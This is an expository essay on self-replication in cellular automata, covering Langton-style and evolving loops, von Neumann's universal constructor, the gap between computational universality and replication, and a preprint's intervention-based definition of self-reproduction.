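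It is hard to say where along this series replication becomes due mainly to the cellular automaton's rule rather than to the structure being copied. Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd (1996), in *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer*, object that essentially everything a cellular automaton does results from its rule, and call the question of trivial replication "far from settled". Langton's loop already relies on the rule to copy signals and add the sheath.

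The laws do differ in how much else they would let a parent build. Von Neumann's and Codd's laws each support a universal constructor. Langton says he made each signal more powerful by giving up some generality in the set as a whole. According to Reggia and colleagues, the designers of such loops wrote their rules for one specific structure. It seems reasonable to say that a law contributes more to the copying, and the parent less, when the law includes steps that are useful only for making that parent. This test is incomplete, because the parity rule copies every pattern but has no steps specific to any one of them.

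### Loops that carry programs

Other researchers made the loops more capable. Sipper describes a 1995 loop by Gianluca Tempesti that carries a program interlaced with its replication signals. Each offspring receives the program and runs it. In the demonstration, the program writes LSL, the initials of Tempesti's laboratory.

Perrier and colleagues attached two columns of cells to a loop like Langton's, one for a program and one for data. Once the parent has built a second loop, a reading signal moves down the program column. For each symbol it passes, it sends a matching signal to the offspring, which adds the symbol to the bottom of a new column. The parent copies the data in the same way and then runs the program. The data column can grow downwards without limit, which makes the system computationally universal. To leave room for these columns, the loops replicate only sideways.

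Each cell in the system has 63 possible states, so a cell and its four neighbours can be in about 992 million combinations. Only 8,503 entries in the rule table change a cell's state, but this is still far more than Langton's loop needs. One program that Perrier and colleagues ran checks whether the parentheses in a sequence match.

Sayama and Nehaniv call computing power of this kind an inessential "add-on", because the loop doesn't need it to replicate. They also say that it hasn't led to self-reproduction with inheritable variation, which may understate the capacity for such variation. If somebody changed a symbol in the program of Perrier and colleagues' loop, the reading signal would copy the changed symbol, and later generations would inherit it. But most such changes would affect what the loops compute, not how well they replicate.

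Hui-Hsien Chou and James Reggia designed loops that compute by replicating. Sipper explains that the loops search for values of several true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. Each loop carries a partial solution, and each offspring differs from its parent by one bit. The automaton destroys loops whose solutions fail. In an example with three variables, the two loops that remain at the end carry the only two solutions. The differences between parents and offspring determine which loops survive, but Chou and Reggia designed those differences and chose the standard of success.

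### Evoloops

Langton also wanted loops to evolve. Sayama and Nehaniv quote a 1986 paper of his in which he proposed introducing variation into the part of the description that codes for any extra machinery, so that natural selection could act on that variation. His own loops gave selection little to act on. Collisions between them could leave debris that no rule removed, and dead loops permanently occupied space that new ones needed.

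Hiroki Sayama solved these problems in two stages. First, he added a state that dissolves a damaged or blocked loop and frees its cells. He then rewrote the rules to handle a wider range of local situations, so that a loop could often survive a collision that altered its program. The result, published in 1999, was the evoloop, which has nine states per cell. A collision between evoloops during replication can change the offspring's sequence of signals. If the offspring can still replicate, it passes on the new sequence.

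Since the signals determine the length of each side, a changed program can produce a loop of a different size. Loops that replicate faster and survive collisions better leave more descendants, although the rules contain no measure of fitness. In a crowded grid, this favours small loops. Chris Salzberg and Sayama later recorded the genetic sequence of every loop in their simulations. They found much more variety than expected, and the loops continued to evolve long after reaching the smallest size.

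An evoloop that differs in size from its parent counts as a copy only if a copy can be any working loop of this kind, rather than one identical to the parent except for position. Its own offspring may match it exactly. The rules don't determine which standard to use, because they apply to single cells and don't define loops or individuals.

The parent isn't the only cause of the new form either, because a collision with another loop caused the change. In the sexyloop, a version Nicolas Oros and Nehaniv presented in 2007, colliding loops exchange genetic information, so an offspring's program can come from more than one loop.

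All of this happens under deterministic rules, so the same initial grid always produces the same mutations and history. Evolution therefore doesn't require chance in the rules. The mutations come from the other loops in the grid, a source that von Neumann's automaton lacked.

Chou and Reggia (1997) had used another source of variation. As Reggia and colleagues explain, a loop in this model leaves a mark when it dissolves. If another loop picks up the mark while starting an arm, its program becomes one signal longer, and it builds an offspring larger than itself. A single rule table supports loops of many sizes, whereas earlier tables were each made for one particular loop.

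### McMullin on what universality was for

Evoloops have inheritable variation and natural selection, but they tend to become smaller, so they don't answer von Neumann's question of how complexity can increase over generations. McMullin (2000) argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that this question was von Neumann's main problem, and that he cared about universal construction because it helped to solve that problem, not because it excluded trivial cases. McMullin calls the question of machine self-reproduction "Burks' problem", after the editor whose account of von Neumann's work strongly influenced later research.

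The argument uses the extra machine F in von Neumann's design. Because the constructor is universal, there is a self-reproducing machine for almost any F, from the simplest to the most complex. A mutation in the description of F leads from one of these machines to another, so a parent can have a more complex offspring that can still reproduce.

Langton's loop has no comparable set of relatives. Its signals can draw and turn a wire, but they can't describe an arbitrary F. The loop shows how little machinery a parent needs to copy itself, but not how its descendants could become more complex. The two aims are compatible, since Mange (2004) presented a self-replicating loop with universal construction.

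If McMullin is right, Langton's objection works against universal construction as a definition of self-reproduction but not against von Neumann's reason for wanting it. Even so, the growth of complexity may not require full universality. Organisms became more complex even though nobody has shown that they are universal constructors. A narrower constructor would be enough if it could build machines more complex than itself and a series of small changes could lead to those machines.

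Universality guarantees that complex machines exist, but not that mutation can reach them through ancestors that all work. Sayama and Nehaniv report that in 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv altered the tape of von Neumann's automaton. Some changes prevented reproduction or produced offspring that couldn't reproduce, some were neutral and passed to later generations, and some made a line of descendants more complex, though Yinusa and Nehaniv had chosen the changes themselves.

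## An automaton that can compute anything but cannot replicate

A world that can host any computation cannot necessarily host something that replicates. A universal constructor has to build machines, whereas a universal computer only has to transform information. People may still expect replication to follow from universal computation, because von Neumann's automaton uses machinery much like a universal computer's and every computationally universal language has self-printing programs. They expected the Game of Life to contain self-replicators before anyone had proved that it did, because it can run any computation.

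In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) show that a cellular automaton can be able to carry out any computation yet unable to support what they consider non-trivial self-replication. They construct an example in a single row of cells. To prove the result, they first defined what it means for a cellular automaton to compute, then found a condition that any world with a suitable replicator would have to meet.

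### Two kinds of universality

A cellular automaton is a grid that keeps changing, without the input, stopping rule and output that a Turing machine has. To say that the grid runs a Turing machine, we need an encoder that turns the machine's tape and state into an initial grid, and a decoder that reads the machine's current tape and state off the grid. We also need a delay function that gives the number of grid steps until the machine's next step. Encoding, running the grid and decoding must give the same result as running the machine directly, for any number of steps.

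If the encoder and decoder can do anything, almost any automaton is universal, because the encoder or decoder can do the computing for it. For example, one automaton's row could hold a Turing machine's starting tape, which never changes, followed by a line of 1s that grows by one at each step. The decoder counts the 1s and runs the Turing machine for that many steps. Another automaton could only shift its whole row to the left. The encoder computes the machine's entire history in advance and writes it along the row, and the decoder reads whichever part has arrived.

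Cotler and colleagues therefore require the encoder, decoder and delay function to finish within a time that is a computable function of how much tape the simulated machine is using. This limit excludes the counting automaton because a machine can run forever on a short tape, and the decoder would eventually run out of time even to count the 1s. It also excludes the shifting automaton, whose encoder never finishes. The encoder may write freely only in a finite region. Outside it, the grid must have a simple background, which in a single row means one repeating pattern on the left and another on the right.

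An automaton is **locally universal** if it can simulate a universal Turing machine within these limits. The simulated computer occupies a bounded region that can grow when the computer needs more tape.

An automaton is **globally universal** if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension across the whole infinite grid. The encoder and decoder translate between cells and blocks of cells, and look only at nearby cells, so neighbours in the simulated grid stay close together in the simulating one. One of Cotler and colleagues' examples uses two of the 256 elementary rules, which govern a row of 0s and 1s where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two nearest neighbours. Under Rule 4, a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are 0. Under Rule 76, a 1 survives unless both its neighbours are 1. Neither rule creates new 1s. If we write 00 for each 0 and 11 for each 1,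 Rule 76 simulates Rule 4:

- A lone 1 becomes 11 with 0s on both sides, which Rule 76 leaves alone.
- Two adjacent 1s become 1111, which Rule 76 turns into 1001. The blocks 10 and 01 both decode as 0, and two adjacent 1s do indeed vanish under Rule 4.

A globally universal automaton is also locally universal, because it can simulate an automaton that runs a universal Turing machine. The converse is false. In a reversible automaton, every state of the grid has exactly one predecessor. Some reversible automata can run a universal computer, but none can simulate an automaton that blanks the whole grid in one step. If one could, we could encode a repeating pattern that isn't blank. The encoded grid would also repeat, and each step would preserve the distance at which it repeats. Only finitely many grids repeat at that distance, and a reversible automaton permutes them, so the grid must eventually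 return to its starting state. Decoding it would then give the original pattern instead of blanks.

Other automata fall short of global universality for algebraic reasons. Hudcová and Krásenský (2023), in *Simulation Limitations of Affine Cellular Automata*, proved that almost every affine automaton can simulate only affine ones. An affine rule adds up cell values and may also add a constant. The parity rule is affine, so it isn't globally universal, even though it copies every pattern.

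### The local self-replicating condition

Cotler and colleagues propose a necessary condition for an automaton to support a universal self-replicator, a pattern that can both replicate and carry out any computation. They don't define non-trivial self-replication, and they call a full characterization an open problem.

Over T steps, where T is at least 2, a finite region of the grid goes through a sequence of T patterns, which must all be different. The grid contains a copy of the sequence if a region of the same shape goes through the same patterns over the next T steps. Copies can be rotated or reflected, and they can start at any point in the sequence, wrapping round from its end to its beginning. An automaton meets the **local self-replicating condition** if, for some sequence and some initial grid, there are times n₁ < n₂ < … at which the grid contains exactly k₁ < k₂ < … copies in regions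 that don't overlap. The initial grid must have a simple background outside some finite region, as it must for an encoder.

Each clause has a purpose:

- Requiring at least two different patterns excludes things that multiply but do nothing, such as marks on a tape.
- Requiring ever larger numbers excludes a single glider, which stays active but never multiplies.
- Requiring an exact, finite number at each of these times excludes activity that a repeating background already contains in infinitely many places.
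- Requiring a simple background excludes a grid in which somebody has hidden infinitely many patterns, timed to appear one after another.
- Requiring separate regions prevents anyone from counting the same activity twice.

The condition doesn't track individual copies, so copies can die as long as the population keeps reaching new highs. It also doesn't directly test whether earlier copies produced later ones. Cotler and colleagues say it captures causation only partly, through the exact counts and the simple background.

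Some replicators may not meet the condition. If each machine in a line builds one successor and then stops for good, the number of machines grows without limit, but only one is active at a time, so no activity multiplies. This may not matter for universal self-replicators, because we could program each machine to keep a pulse circulating after it has finished building. The number of pulses would then grow with the number of machines. So the condition makes more sense as a requirement on worlds than on each replicator in them.

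### Testing the condition on the parity rule

Langton's and Byl's loops meet the condition, and Cotler and colleagues say that von Neumann's automaton does too. They don't apply it to the parity rule, but that rule also meets every clause. In the single-row version, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If 1101 starts alone in a blank row, the six cells made up of 1101 and one blank cell on each side change from 011010 to 111001 in one step, which is a sequence of two different patterns. At steps 16, 48, 112 and so on, the row consists of two, four, eight and more copies of 1101, with 28 blank cells between neighbouring copies. Each copy then goes through the same sequence.

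A sequence in which one cell changes from 0 to 1 is enough to show the same thing. A change from 1 to 0 also counts as a copy, because copies can start at a different point. Starting from a lone 1, the row after 2ⁿ − 1 steps has 2ⁿ ones, with a 0 between each neighbouring pair. At the next step they all become 0 and two new ones appear beyond the ends, so 2ⁿ + 2 cells change. This gives 4, 6, 10 and 18 changes after steps 1, 3, 7 and 15.

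By the same method, the condition admits the cell that turns on all its neighbours, because step t turns on 8t new cells. Cotler and colleagues intended the two-step requirement to exclude this case, and they explain it informally as requiring a component with a period of at least two. But the formal definition requires only two different patterns in a row, not a cycle.

Requiring the sequence to repeat would exclude the spreading cell, because each of its cells changes only once, but it wouldn't exclude the parity rule. Under that rule, a row made of repeated 10010s turns into repeated 01100s, then 11110s, then 10010s again. If we cut out a long finite stretch, its middle goes through the cycle several times before any disturbance from the ends reaches it. The rule copies the whole stretch as it copies anything else, so it also increases the number of places where the cycle occurs.

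*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* requires a definition of self-reproduction to exclude both of these kinds of dynamics, so the local self-replicating condition would be far too permissive as a definition. But Cotler and colleagues use it only as a necessary condition, and there its permissiveness is an advantage, because failing a test that even the parity rule passes strengthens the case that an automaton can't support non-trivial replication.

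They suggest a further standard in discussing Lenia, a continuous relative of cellular automata in which small blobs can split in two. They consider this splitting trivial, partly because the process copies only one kind of object, like a printer with a single file loaded rather than a photocopier. This standard wouldn't exclude the parity rule, which copies everything, but it seems to count against Langton's loop, which they accept as non-trivial.

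### The non-talking heads automaton

Cotler and colleagues' counterexample is a row of cells that serves as the tape of a Turing machine. Each cell holds a tape symbol, a direction mark or a blank in place of one, and possibly a head in some state. A head works like the control unit of a Turing machine, but when it leaves a cell, it also marks the direction in which it went. A head halts permanently in two situations:

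1. It is next to another head, in which case both halt.
2. It is about to move right onto a cell marked "right", or left onto a cell marked "left".

The marks never stop a head that is alone on an initially unmarked tape. After leaving a cell by moving right, the head is to the right of that cell and can return only by moving left. So if a head moves right onto a cell marked "right", either another head left that mark or it was there from the start. A lone head can therefore run the program of a universal Turing machine without interruption, so the automaton is locally universal.

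The paper's transition table doesn't quite match this account. Its last case would put a halted head into an empty cell next to a head that stays in place, but the verbal description and the proofs leave such cells empty.

Under the rules as described, heads never multiply. A cell can change only if a head is on it or moves onto it, so each head changes at most two cells per step. Each copy of an activity needs its own changing cell. If the initial row contains finitely many heads, the number of copies can never exceed twice the number of heads, so the row can't meet the local self-replicating condition.

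The automaton can't meet Moore's older definition either. A pattern with heads can't appear in two places at once, because that would take twice as many heads as it began with, and a pattern without heads never changes. So this part of the result doesn't depend on accepting the new condition.

The marks are needed because a background can contain infinitely many heads. Suppose there were no marks and the tape had idle heads all along it. An active head might write instructions where an idle one would read them, which would activate it, and that head might do the same to the next. Activity would spread without any new heads being made, much as a virus multiplies by using machinery already in the cell.

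Cotler and colleagues prove that the marks prevent this by showing that a head always stays strictly between the starting positions of its two neighbours. Suppose a head is moving left towards the cell where its left neighbour started. There are three possibilities:

- The neighbour is still there, so both heads halt when they become adjacent.
- The neighbour has moved right, so the two have already met and halted.
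- The neighbour has moved left and marked its starting cell "left", so the approaching head halts before it can enter.

Each head is therefore confined to its own stretch of tape. A background of heads eventually settles into repeating blocks that don't affect one another. Whatever we place in the middle can disturb the nearest block on each side, for example by making some of its heads halt, but not the blocks beyond. Any activity not already in the background stays within a finite stretch of the row, which has room for only finitely many copies. Activity already in the background doesn't count, because it occurs infinitely often.

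A lone head can still fill blank tape with endless copies of a text, even a full description of its own program. Cotler and colleagues compare the automaton to a biological system that can read its genes and make proteins from them but can't replicate. Self-printing programs have the same limitation.

The counterexample is less surprising given that a head can't make another head under this law, just as an ordinary Turing machine can't build a second one. Moving to a cellular automaton doesn't by itself remove that limitation, and even an unlimited supply of ready-made heads may not help. But Cotler and colleagues designed the law to prevent replication, so we can't infer from their example how often universal computation occurs without replication. They say that most natural examples, such as the Game of Life, are both locally and globally universal.

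### Between local and global universality

The result is part of a strict hierarchy. Every globally universal automaton supports universal self-replication, and every automaton that supports universal self-replication is locally universal, but neither statement holds in reverse.

| Automaton | Locally universal | Supports universal self-replication | Globally universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-talking heads | yes | no | no |
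| A reversible automaton that simulates von Neumann's | yes | yes | no |
| Game of Life | yes | yes | yes |
| Rule 110 | yes | conjectured | unknown |

The reversible example comes from Tommaso Toffoli's proof that any automaton can be simulated by a reversible one with one more dimension. A three-dimensional reversible automaton can therefore simulate von Neumann's two-dimensional grid, including his replicator, although no reversible automaton is globally universal.

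The middle level of the hierarchy has no exact definition, because nobody has fully characterized non-trivial self-replication. Cotler and colleagues assume that an automaton supports such replication if it can simulate von Neumann's grid block by block. This seems reasonable, since the encoding keeps separate machines separate. The result about non-talking heads requires only that the local self-replicating condition be necessary for non-trivial self-replication.

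Universal self-replication doesn't need two dimensions. Von Neumann's machine builds its offspring above and to the right of itself, so each generation sits higher on the grid. Cotler and colleagues modify James Thatcher's simplified version of the machine to build at the parent's own height. The machine extends its arm one cell to the right for each symbol it reads on its tape, until the arm is past the tape. It then lowers the arm by a fixed distance and builds the offspring there. Everything stays within a strip at most 2,000 cells high. If we treat each column of the strip as one cell, we get a one-dimensional automaton with 29²⁰⁰⁰ states per cell. The computer scientist Alvy Ray Smith had already described a one-dimensional universal self-replicator, but Cotler and colleagues object that the automaton's rule did the copying.

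They conjecture that a one-dimensional reversible automaton can support universal self-replication too. Simulating their irreversible replicator in one doesn't seem to be enough. In one known method, each simulated step takes longer as more cells are in use, so replicators would slow down as they multiplied, and no sequence with a fixed number of steps would recur in all the copies.

Rule 110 has only two states per cell. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1. Wolfram conjectured that the rule could run any computation, and Matthew Cook proved it by simulating a cyclic tag system. Such a system has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of words, which it cycles through. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was Y, adds the current word to the end. In Rule 110, stationary patterns represent the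 string. An endless stream of moving patterns brings the list of words from the right, and another stream from the left fixes newly added symbols in place.

Cook's work didn't specify the decoder or the delay function. Cotler and colleagues supply both and show that they take at most polynomial time, so Rule 110 is locally universal by their definition. But the background contains the list of words, which acts as the program, repeated forever to the right. A replicator built this way would have to use the streams already in its environment or make its own.

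Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110 does support universal self-replication, and suspect that a modest extension of Cook's construction might be enough to prove it. A proof that the rule is globally universal would also prove the conjecture, but nobody has found one. Disproving global universality requires showing that no encoding works. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) does this for Rule 218. Its method counts the bits that two people, each knowing half of the initial row, must exchange to predict a later cell. For Rule 218, this number grows only with the logarithm of the row's length, which is too slow for a globally universal automaton. *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata* (2014) gives similarly simple ways to predict many other elementary rules, but leaves 33 undecided, including Rule 110. If the conjecture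 is false, Rule 110 is locally universal but can't support universal self-replication, and would be a much simpler example of such an automaton than the non-talking heads.

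## Telling what is built from what is copied by changing the parent

The parity rule meets Cotler and colleagues' condition because the condition depends on the number of copies, not on what made them. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, an unreviewed preprint dated November 2026, proposes testing what made them by changing part of the parent and seeing whether the change reaches the offspring. Its author, Konstantin Doubrovinski, posed the question and directed the work. According to the preprint's declaration, an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, proposed and wrote the definitions and proofs in the section on self-reproduction.

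### Two worlds with the same history

Imagine a world of objects that each consist of a tape and a machine, both strings of 0s and 1s. Every object has two children, and a fixed rule determines them from the parent. The founder has the tape 10110 and the machine 101, which matches the first three digits of the tape. Now take two such worlds with different rules:

- In the rebuilding world, each child gets the parent's tape and a new machine made from the first three digits of that tape.
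- In the copying world, each child gets the parent's tape and a copy of the parent's machine.

In both worlds, the founder has two children, each with the tape 10110 and the machine 101, then four identical grandchildren, and so on forever. The two worlds' descendants differ only when somebody changes the founder.

| Change to the founder | Children in the rebuilding world | Children in the copying world |
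|---|---|---|
| none | tape 10110, machine 101 | tape 10110, machine 101 |
| machine becomes 001 | tape 10110, machine 101 | tape 10110, machine 001 |
| tape becomes 00110 | tape 00110, machine 001 | tape 00110, machine 101 |

Any test that uses only the undisturbed history must give the same result for both worlds, because their histories are the same. This applies to offspring counts, correlations and every measure based on Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program computes the machine from the tape in both worlds, so its existence doesn't show that the machine came from the tape.

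The example leaves out the process by which a parent makes its children, but watching that process would not necessarily show what is built and what is copied. Suppose that in a cellular automaton a signal reads each digit of the machine together with the corresponding digit of the tape, then writes one digit in the offspring. If the two digits agree, it writes that digit. If they disagree, it writes the tape's digit under one law and the machine's digit under another. In an undisturbed run the digits never disagree, so the two laws produce histories that match cell by cell.

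The difference is in the law, so anyone who knows the law can work out what a changed parent would do. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this kind of change an intervention, in which we set one variable from outside and observe what follows. In a cellular automaton, that means running the law from a different starting grid. We could also tell which world a history came from if a stray signal had damaged one machine in the family tree.

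### What counts as a descendant

In a cellular automaton we first have to pick out the offspring. Doubrovinski draws a box around the parent, with a border of blank cells, and looks some steps later at another box of the same size and shape that also has a blank border. Let P be the contents of the parent's box at the start and O the contents of the other box later on. E is the environment, here the rest of the starting grid that is close enough to affect O. The symbol θ stands for the law, the number of steps and the positions of the two boxes. For a tolerance of k bits, O is a descendant of P if it meets three conditions:

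1. **Determination:** K(O | θ, P) ≤ k, so the parent determines the offspring.
2. **Independence:** K(O | θ, E) ≥ K(O | θ) − k, so knowing the environment hardly helps to describe the offspring.
3. **Recovery:** K(P | θ, O) ≤ k, so a short program can recover the parent from the offspring.

Suppose two identical records of a million coin tosses lie in a grid whose law leaves every cell unchanged. Each record determines the other, so determination and recovery hold. But K(O | θ) is close to a million, while K(O | θ, E) is close to zero because the second record is part of the first one's environment. Independence therefore fails, and neither record counts as the other's offspring.

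In an otherwise blank grid, the law and the parent fix everything that happens later, and the environment contains no information. Determination and independence therefore hold automatically, and only recovery needs to be tested. The recovery test helps with Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's problem that parent and offspring rarely match at the same moment. If running the offspring alone for another s steps turns it into the parent, a program can recover the parent with little more than the log₂ s bits needed to specify s. But a photographic negative also passes, and so does a blueprint if the program that reads blueprints is shorter than k bits.

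In a crowded grid, an offspring can fail the independence condition even if its parent built it without help. This happens when an exact copy of the parent already lies nearby, because a program can compute the offspring from that copy. The definition therefore works best for a founder in empty space.

Doubrovinski gives a reason for using Kolmogorov complexity here. Any notion of "y is determined by x up to k bits" agrees with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, up to logarithmic terms, if it meets three requirements. First, a program can eventually confirm every true case. Second, for each x, at most about 2^k strings y qualify. Third, applying a computable recoding to x increases k by at most the length of the program that does the recoding.

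This doesn't determine how large k should be, and the choice matters a lot for small patterns. Langton's loop fits in a rectangle of 150 cells with eight possible states each, so 450 bits are enough to write it out. If k is much larger than that, any non-blank box of the right size in a blank grid counts as a descendant of the loop, because the recovering program can contain the loop.

### Heritable and somatic regions

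To find out which parts of a parent carry information to the offspring, we choose a region of the parent and replace its contents with a filling δ, in which each cell can have any of the automaton's states. We leave the rest of the parent unchanged and run the law again. Let O′ be the contents of the same box at the same time as before.

- The region is **heritable** if, for at least half of all fillings, K(δ | θ, rest, O′) ≤ k. The offspring's box then reveals what the filling was.
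- The region is **somatic** if, for at least half of all fillings, knowing O′ shortens the description of δ by at most k bits. In symbols, K(δ | θ, rest) − K(δ | θ, rest, O′) ≤ k, up to logarithmic terms.

The distinction follows the biologist August Weismann's division between the germ line, whose changes pass to the next generation, and the body, whose changes don't. With a million digits instead of three, the machine would still be somatic in the rebuilding world and heritable in the copying world, and the tape would still be heritable in both.

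The threshold of one half is a convention, and it gives an odd result at the boundary, where a region can be both heritable and somatic. Suppose each cell has two states, and the law copies a region faithfully if its first cell is 1 but destroys the offspring if that cell is 0. Then exactly half of the region's possible fillings are copied, and for the other half the offspring is destroyed.

A more serious difficulty is that a filling counts as not inherited if it stops the parent from having children. A third world works like the copying world, except that only objects with the machine 101 or 001 have children. Objects with any of the other six possible machines have none, so most changes to the machine count as not inherited, and the machine counts as somatic. Yet if we change a parent's machine from 101 to 001, its children get 001, because the law copies the parent's machine.

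Most machines resemble this third case, since a random filling of the cells almost never produces a working machine. The test can therefore classify a copied machine as somatic merely because it is fragile, obscuring the difference the two-world example was meant to show. One remedy would be to consider only changes that leave the parent able to reproduce. The machine in von Neumann's automaton would still count as somatic under that version, because damage that leaves D working doesn't reach the offspring.

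### The four conditions for self-reproduction

Doubrovinski divides the parent into two regions, one holding the code γ and the other the machine m, and calls it a self-reproducer if it meets four conditions:

1. **Proliferation:** for every number N, there is a time at which the grid contains at least N separate descendants.
2. **Heritability:** for at least one descendant, the code's region is heritable and the machine's region is somatic.
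3. **Decodability:** K(m | law, box, γ) ≤ c, so a program of about c bits can work out the machine from the code.
4. **Agency:** if we blank out the machine, the code stops multiplying. The number of separate boxes from which a short program can recover the code then never exceeds some fixed bound.

If the parent is complex enough, proliferation also makes the information shared between separate regions grow without limit. Eight copies of a record of a million coin tosses take about eight million bits to describe separately but only about one million together.

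Neither world contains a self-reproducer. The copying world fails the heritability condition because changes to the machine reach the children. The rebuilding world fails the agency condition because every object has two children with its tape, whatever its machine. In both worlds the rule produces the children, and the worlds differ only in where the rule gets the child's machine.

The table shows how the definition treats the cases that it is supposed to exclude.

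| Parent | Condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cell that turns its neighbours on | proliferation | its live cells stay in one connected piece |
| Any pattern under the parity rule | agency | the rule copies whatever is left of the pattern |
| The constructor A with its description | proliferation | its products have no description, so they aren't descendants |
| The copier B with a description | proliferation | its products have no machine, so they aren't descendants |
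| A description alone, with B in the environment | agency | B copies whatever is left of the description |

We can call the first two cells of the pattern 1101 the code and the last two the machine. Blanking out the machine leaves 1100, and after four steps the parity rule produces two copies of 1100, just as it would have produced two copies of 1101. The same happens however we divide the pattern, because the rule copies every pattern.

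The exclusions of the constructor and the copier are less secure because they rest on recovery, which compares information rather than function. A short program with the description format built in can derive I(A) from a bare A, and a similar program can derive B from I(B). Recovery therefore fails only while k is smaller than the length of these programs.

Suppose k is larger, and a copier keeps making copies of I(B), its own description. Each copy then counts as a descendant. If the copier can handle most tapes, changes to the tape reappear in the copies, while changes to the machine don't. A short program can decode the machine from the tape, and the tape does nothing once we remove the machine. All four conditions hold even though every product is an inert row of marks, because none of the conditions requires the offspring to be able to reproduce. We could require k to be small, or require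 at least some descendants to meet the conditions themselves. The second option seems closer to what self-reproduction means.

### Why von Neumann's automaton is still a conjecture

Doubrovinski intends the definition to include von Neumann's automaton but doesn't prove that it does. In the preprint, Doubrovinski proves that an object in an otherwise blank grid is a self-reproducer if its exact copies multiply without limit, its code is heritable, its machine is somatic, and its code doesn't multiply alone. Doubrovinski then conjectures that some complete version of von Neumann's automaton has these properties, with a value of c about as large as the program that reads its descriptions.

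Parts of the conjecture look easy. Complete machines for the original 29-state rule exist, and the cellular automaton simulator Golly includes one. The machine is decodable by design, because the tape describes it. The tape alone should also be harmless. As Pesavento explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, cells in quiescent states don't change until an excited cell acts on them, and the tape consists entirely of quiescent cells.

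Proliferation is harder to establish, because a simulation can check only finitely many generations. A proof would have to show that the constructor builds whatever the tape describes, that the copier copies the tape, and that no machine ever collides with a relative. Even a line in which each machine builds only one offspring and then comes to rest intact would count as proliferation, because resting machines still count as descendants.

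Heritability may be the real obstacle. Doubrovinski expects counting arguments to establish it once we understand how the parts of the machine work. But for designs like Pesavento's, counting seems to show that heritability fails. His tape, like von Neumann's, uses only two cell states, while his rule has 32. A random filling can put any of the 32 states in any cell, so it carries five bits per cell. A machine that reads each cell as a 0 or a 1 can pass on at most one of those five bits. On a tape of 145,315 cells, the length in the 1995 implementation, it would lose about 580,000 bits. The whole automaton takes only about 32,000 bits to specify, so a tolerance k large enough to allow that loss would make the definition useless.

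Restricting the fillings to 0s and 1s doesn't solve the problem, because Pesavento's machine groups the digits in fives, and the group 11011 switches it to its next phase. A proper tape has three of these markers, at its beginning, at its end and between its two main parts. A random tape of the same length has 29,063 groups, of which about 900 would be 11011. The machine would run through its phases long before it had copied the tape.

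So the conjecture seems to need either a copier that can handle almost any tape or a narrower class of changes. For example, we could keep the markers and allow only changes that replace one valid building instruction with another. Von Neumann's example of an inherited mutation, a single changed mark in the description of the extra machine, could be one of these changes. But if theorists can choose the class of changes for each design, whether a region is heritable depends partly on that choice.

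### How much of the copying the object does

Some objects satisfy the definition but do very little of the copying. Suppose a law copies a row of code cells whenever a catalyst cell touches it, then places a new catalyst next to the copy. A catalyst with a row of a million random code cells can meet all four conditions, because the code stops multiplying without the catalyst. Yet the law does nearly all the copying, and the code contributes nothing to it.

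Doubrovinski therefore adds a measure of how much the object does, based on replacing its machine. A substitute m′ is productive if the original object, including its original machine, still multiplies without limit when the founder starts with m′ instead of m. The amount of self-reproduction, written ν, is the complexity of the simplest productive substitute:

ν = the smallest value of K(m′ | law, position of the machine) for any productive m′.

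For the catalyst, ν is only a few bits plus a constant. It is equally small if any machine cell can trigger the copying and the law then writes the offspring's machine from the code, since one cell can then replace a parent machine that can have thousands. Parts of a machine that play no role in reproduction don't increase ν either, because a substitute can leave them out. If the original machine is itself productive, ν can't exceed the machine's complexity given the law, which is at most about 5n bits for a machine in a rectangle of n cells with 32 states each.

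The measure has two limits. The first follows from a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A consistent formal theory can prove K(z) > L for a particular string z only if L is below some constant. Otherwise a program could search the theory's proofs for the first one showing that some string has complexity above L, and print that string. The program needs only the axioms and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write down, so for large L the program is shorter than L bits. But no program that short can print a string with complexity above L. We can therefore show that ν is small by exhibiting a simple substitute, but we can't prove that ν exceeds a fixed constant for any particular object.

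The other limit is that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count computing time. A short program might find a productive machine from the law alone by testing one candidate after another. If such a program exists for von Neumann's grid, ν is small there too, however intricate the machine is. But a productive machine has to lead to arbitrarily many copies, and a candidate that has led to a thousand may still fail later, so it isn't known whether a short search program could identify the right one.

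Doubrovinski instead measures the length of a proof in a chosen formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The certified amount of self-reproduction is the length of the shortest proof in that theory that some productive substitute exists. The statement to be proved includes the law, the starting grid and the original machine, so none of these adds to the amount. If the theory contains no such proof, the amount is infinite.

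Search doesn't shorten such a proof the way it can shorten a description. Running a machine can prove that it leads to N copies by a certain time, but no number of runs can prove that the copies never stop coming. Doubrovinski supports this with Löb's theorem, by which a theory can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S" only if it can already prove S. Chaitin's limit doesn't apply either, because we can decide whether the certified amount is above L by checking whether each text of up to L bits is a proof. This is possible only in principle, since for L = 300 there are more than 10^90 texts to check.

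The certified amount depends on the theory, because a stronger theory can have much shorter proofs of the same statement. Changing the universal machine shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but no comparable result limits how much proof lengths change from one theory to another. Doubrovinski expects the amount to be small for catalysts and much larger for von Neumann's automaton, where a proof would have to cover how the constructor and the copier work. Nobody has worked out the amount for specific rules.

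A proof can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to what the object contributes. Suppose another pattern in the grid searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) and sends out a pulse whenever it finds a pair, and each pulse allows a catalyst to act once. Whether the copies multiply without limit then depends on whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. The catalyst does as little as before, and ν is still small. But the certified amount is at least the length of a proof that settles the twin prime question, and it is infinite if the chosen theory can't settle it.

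### Replicators that don't fit the definition

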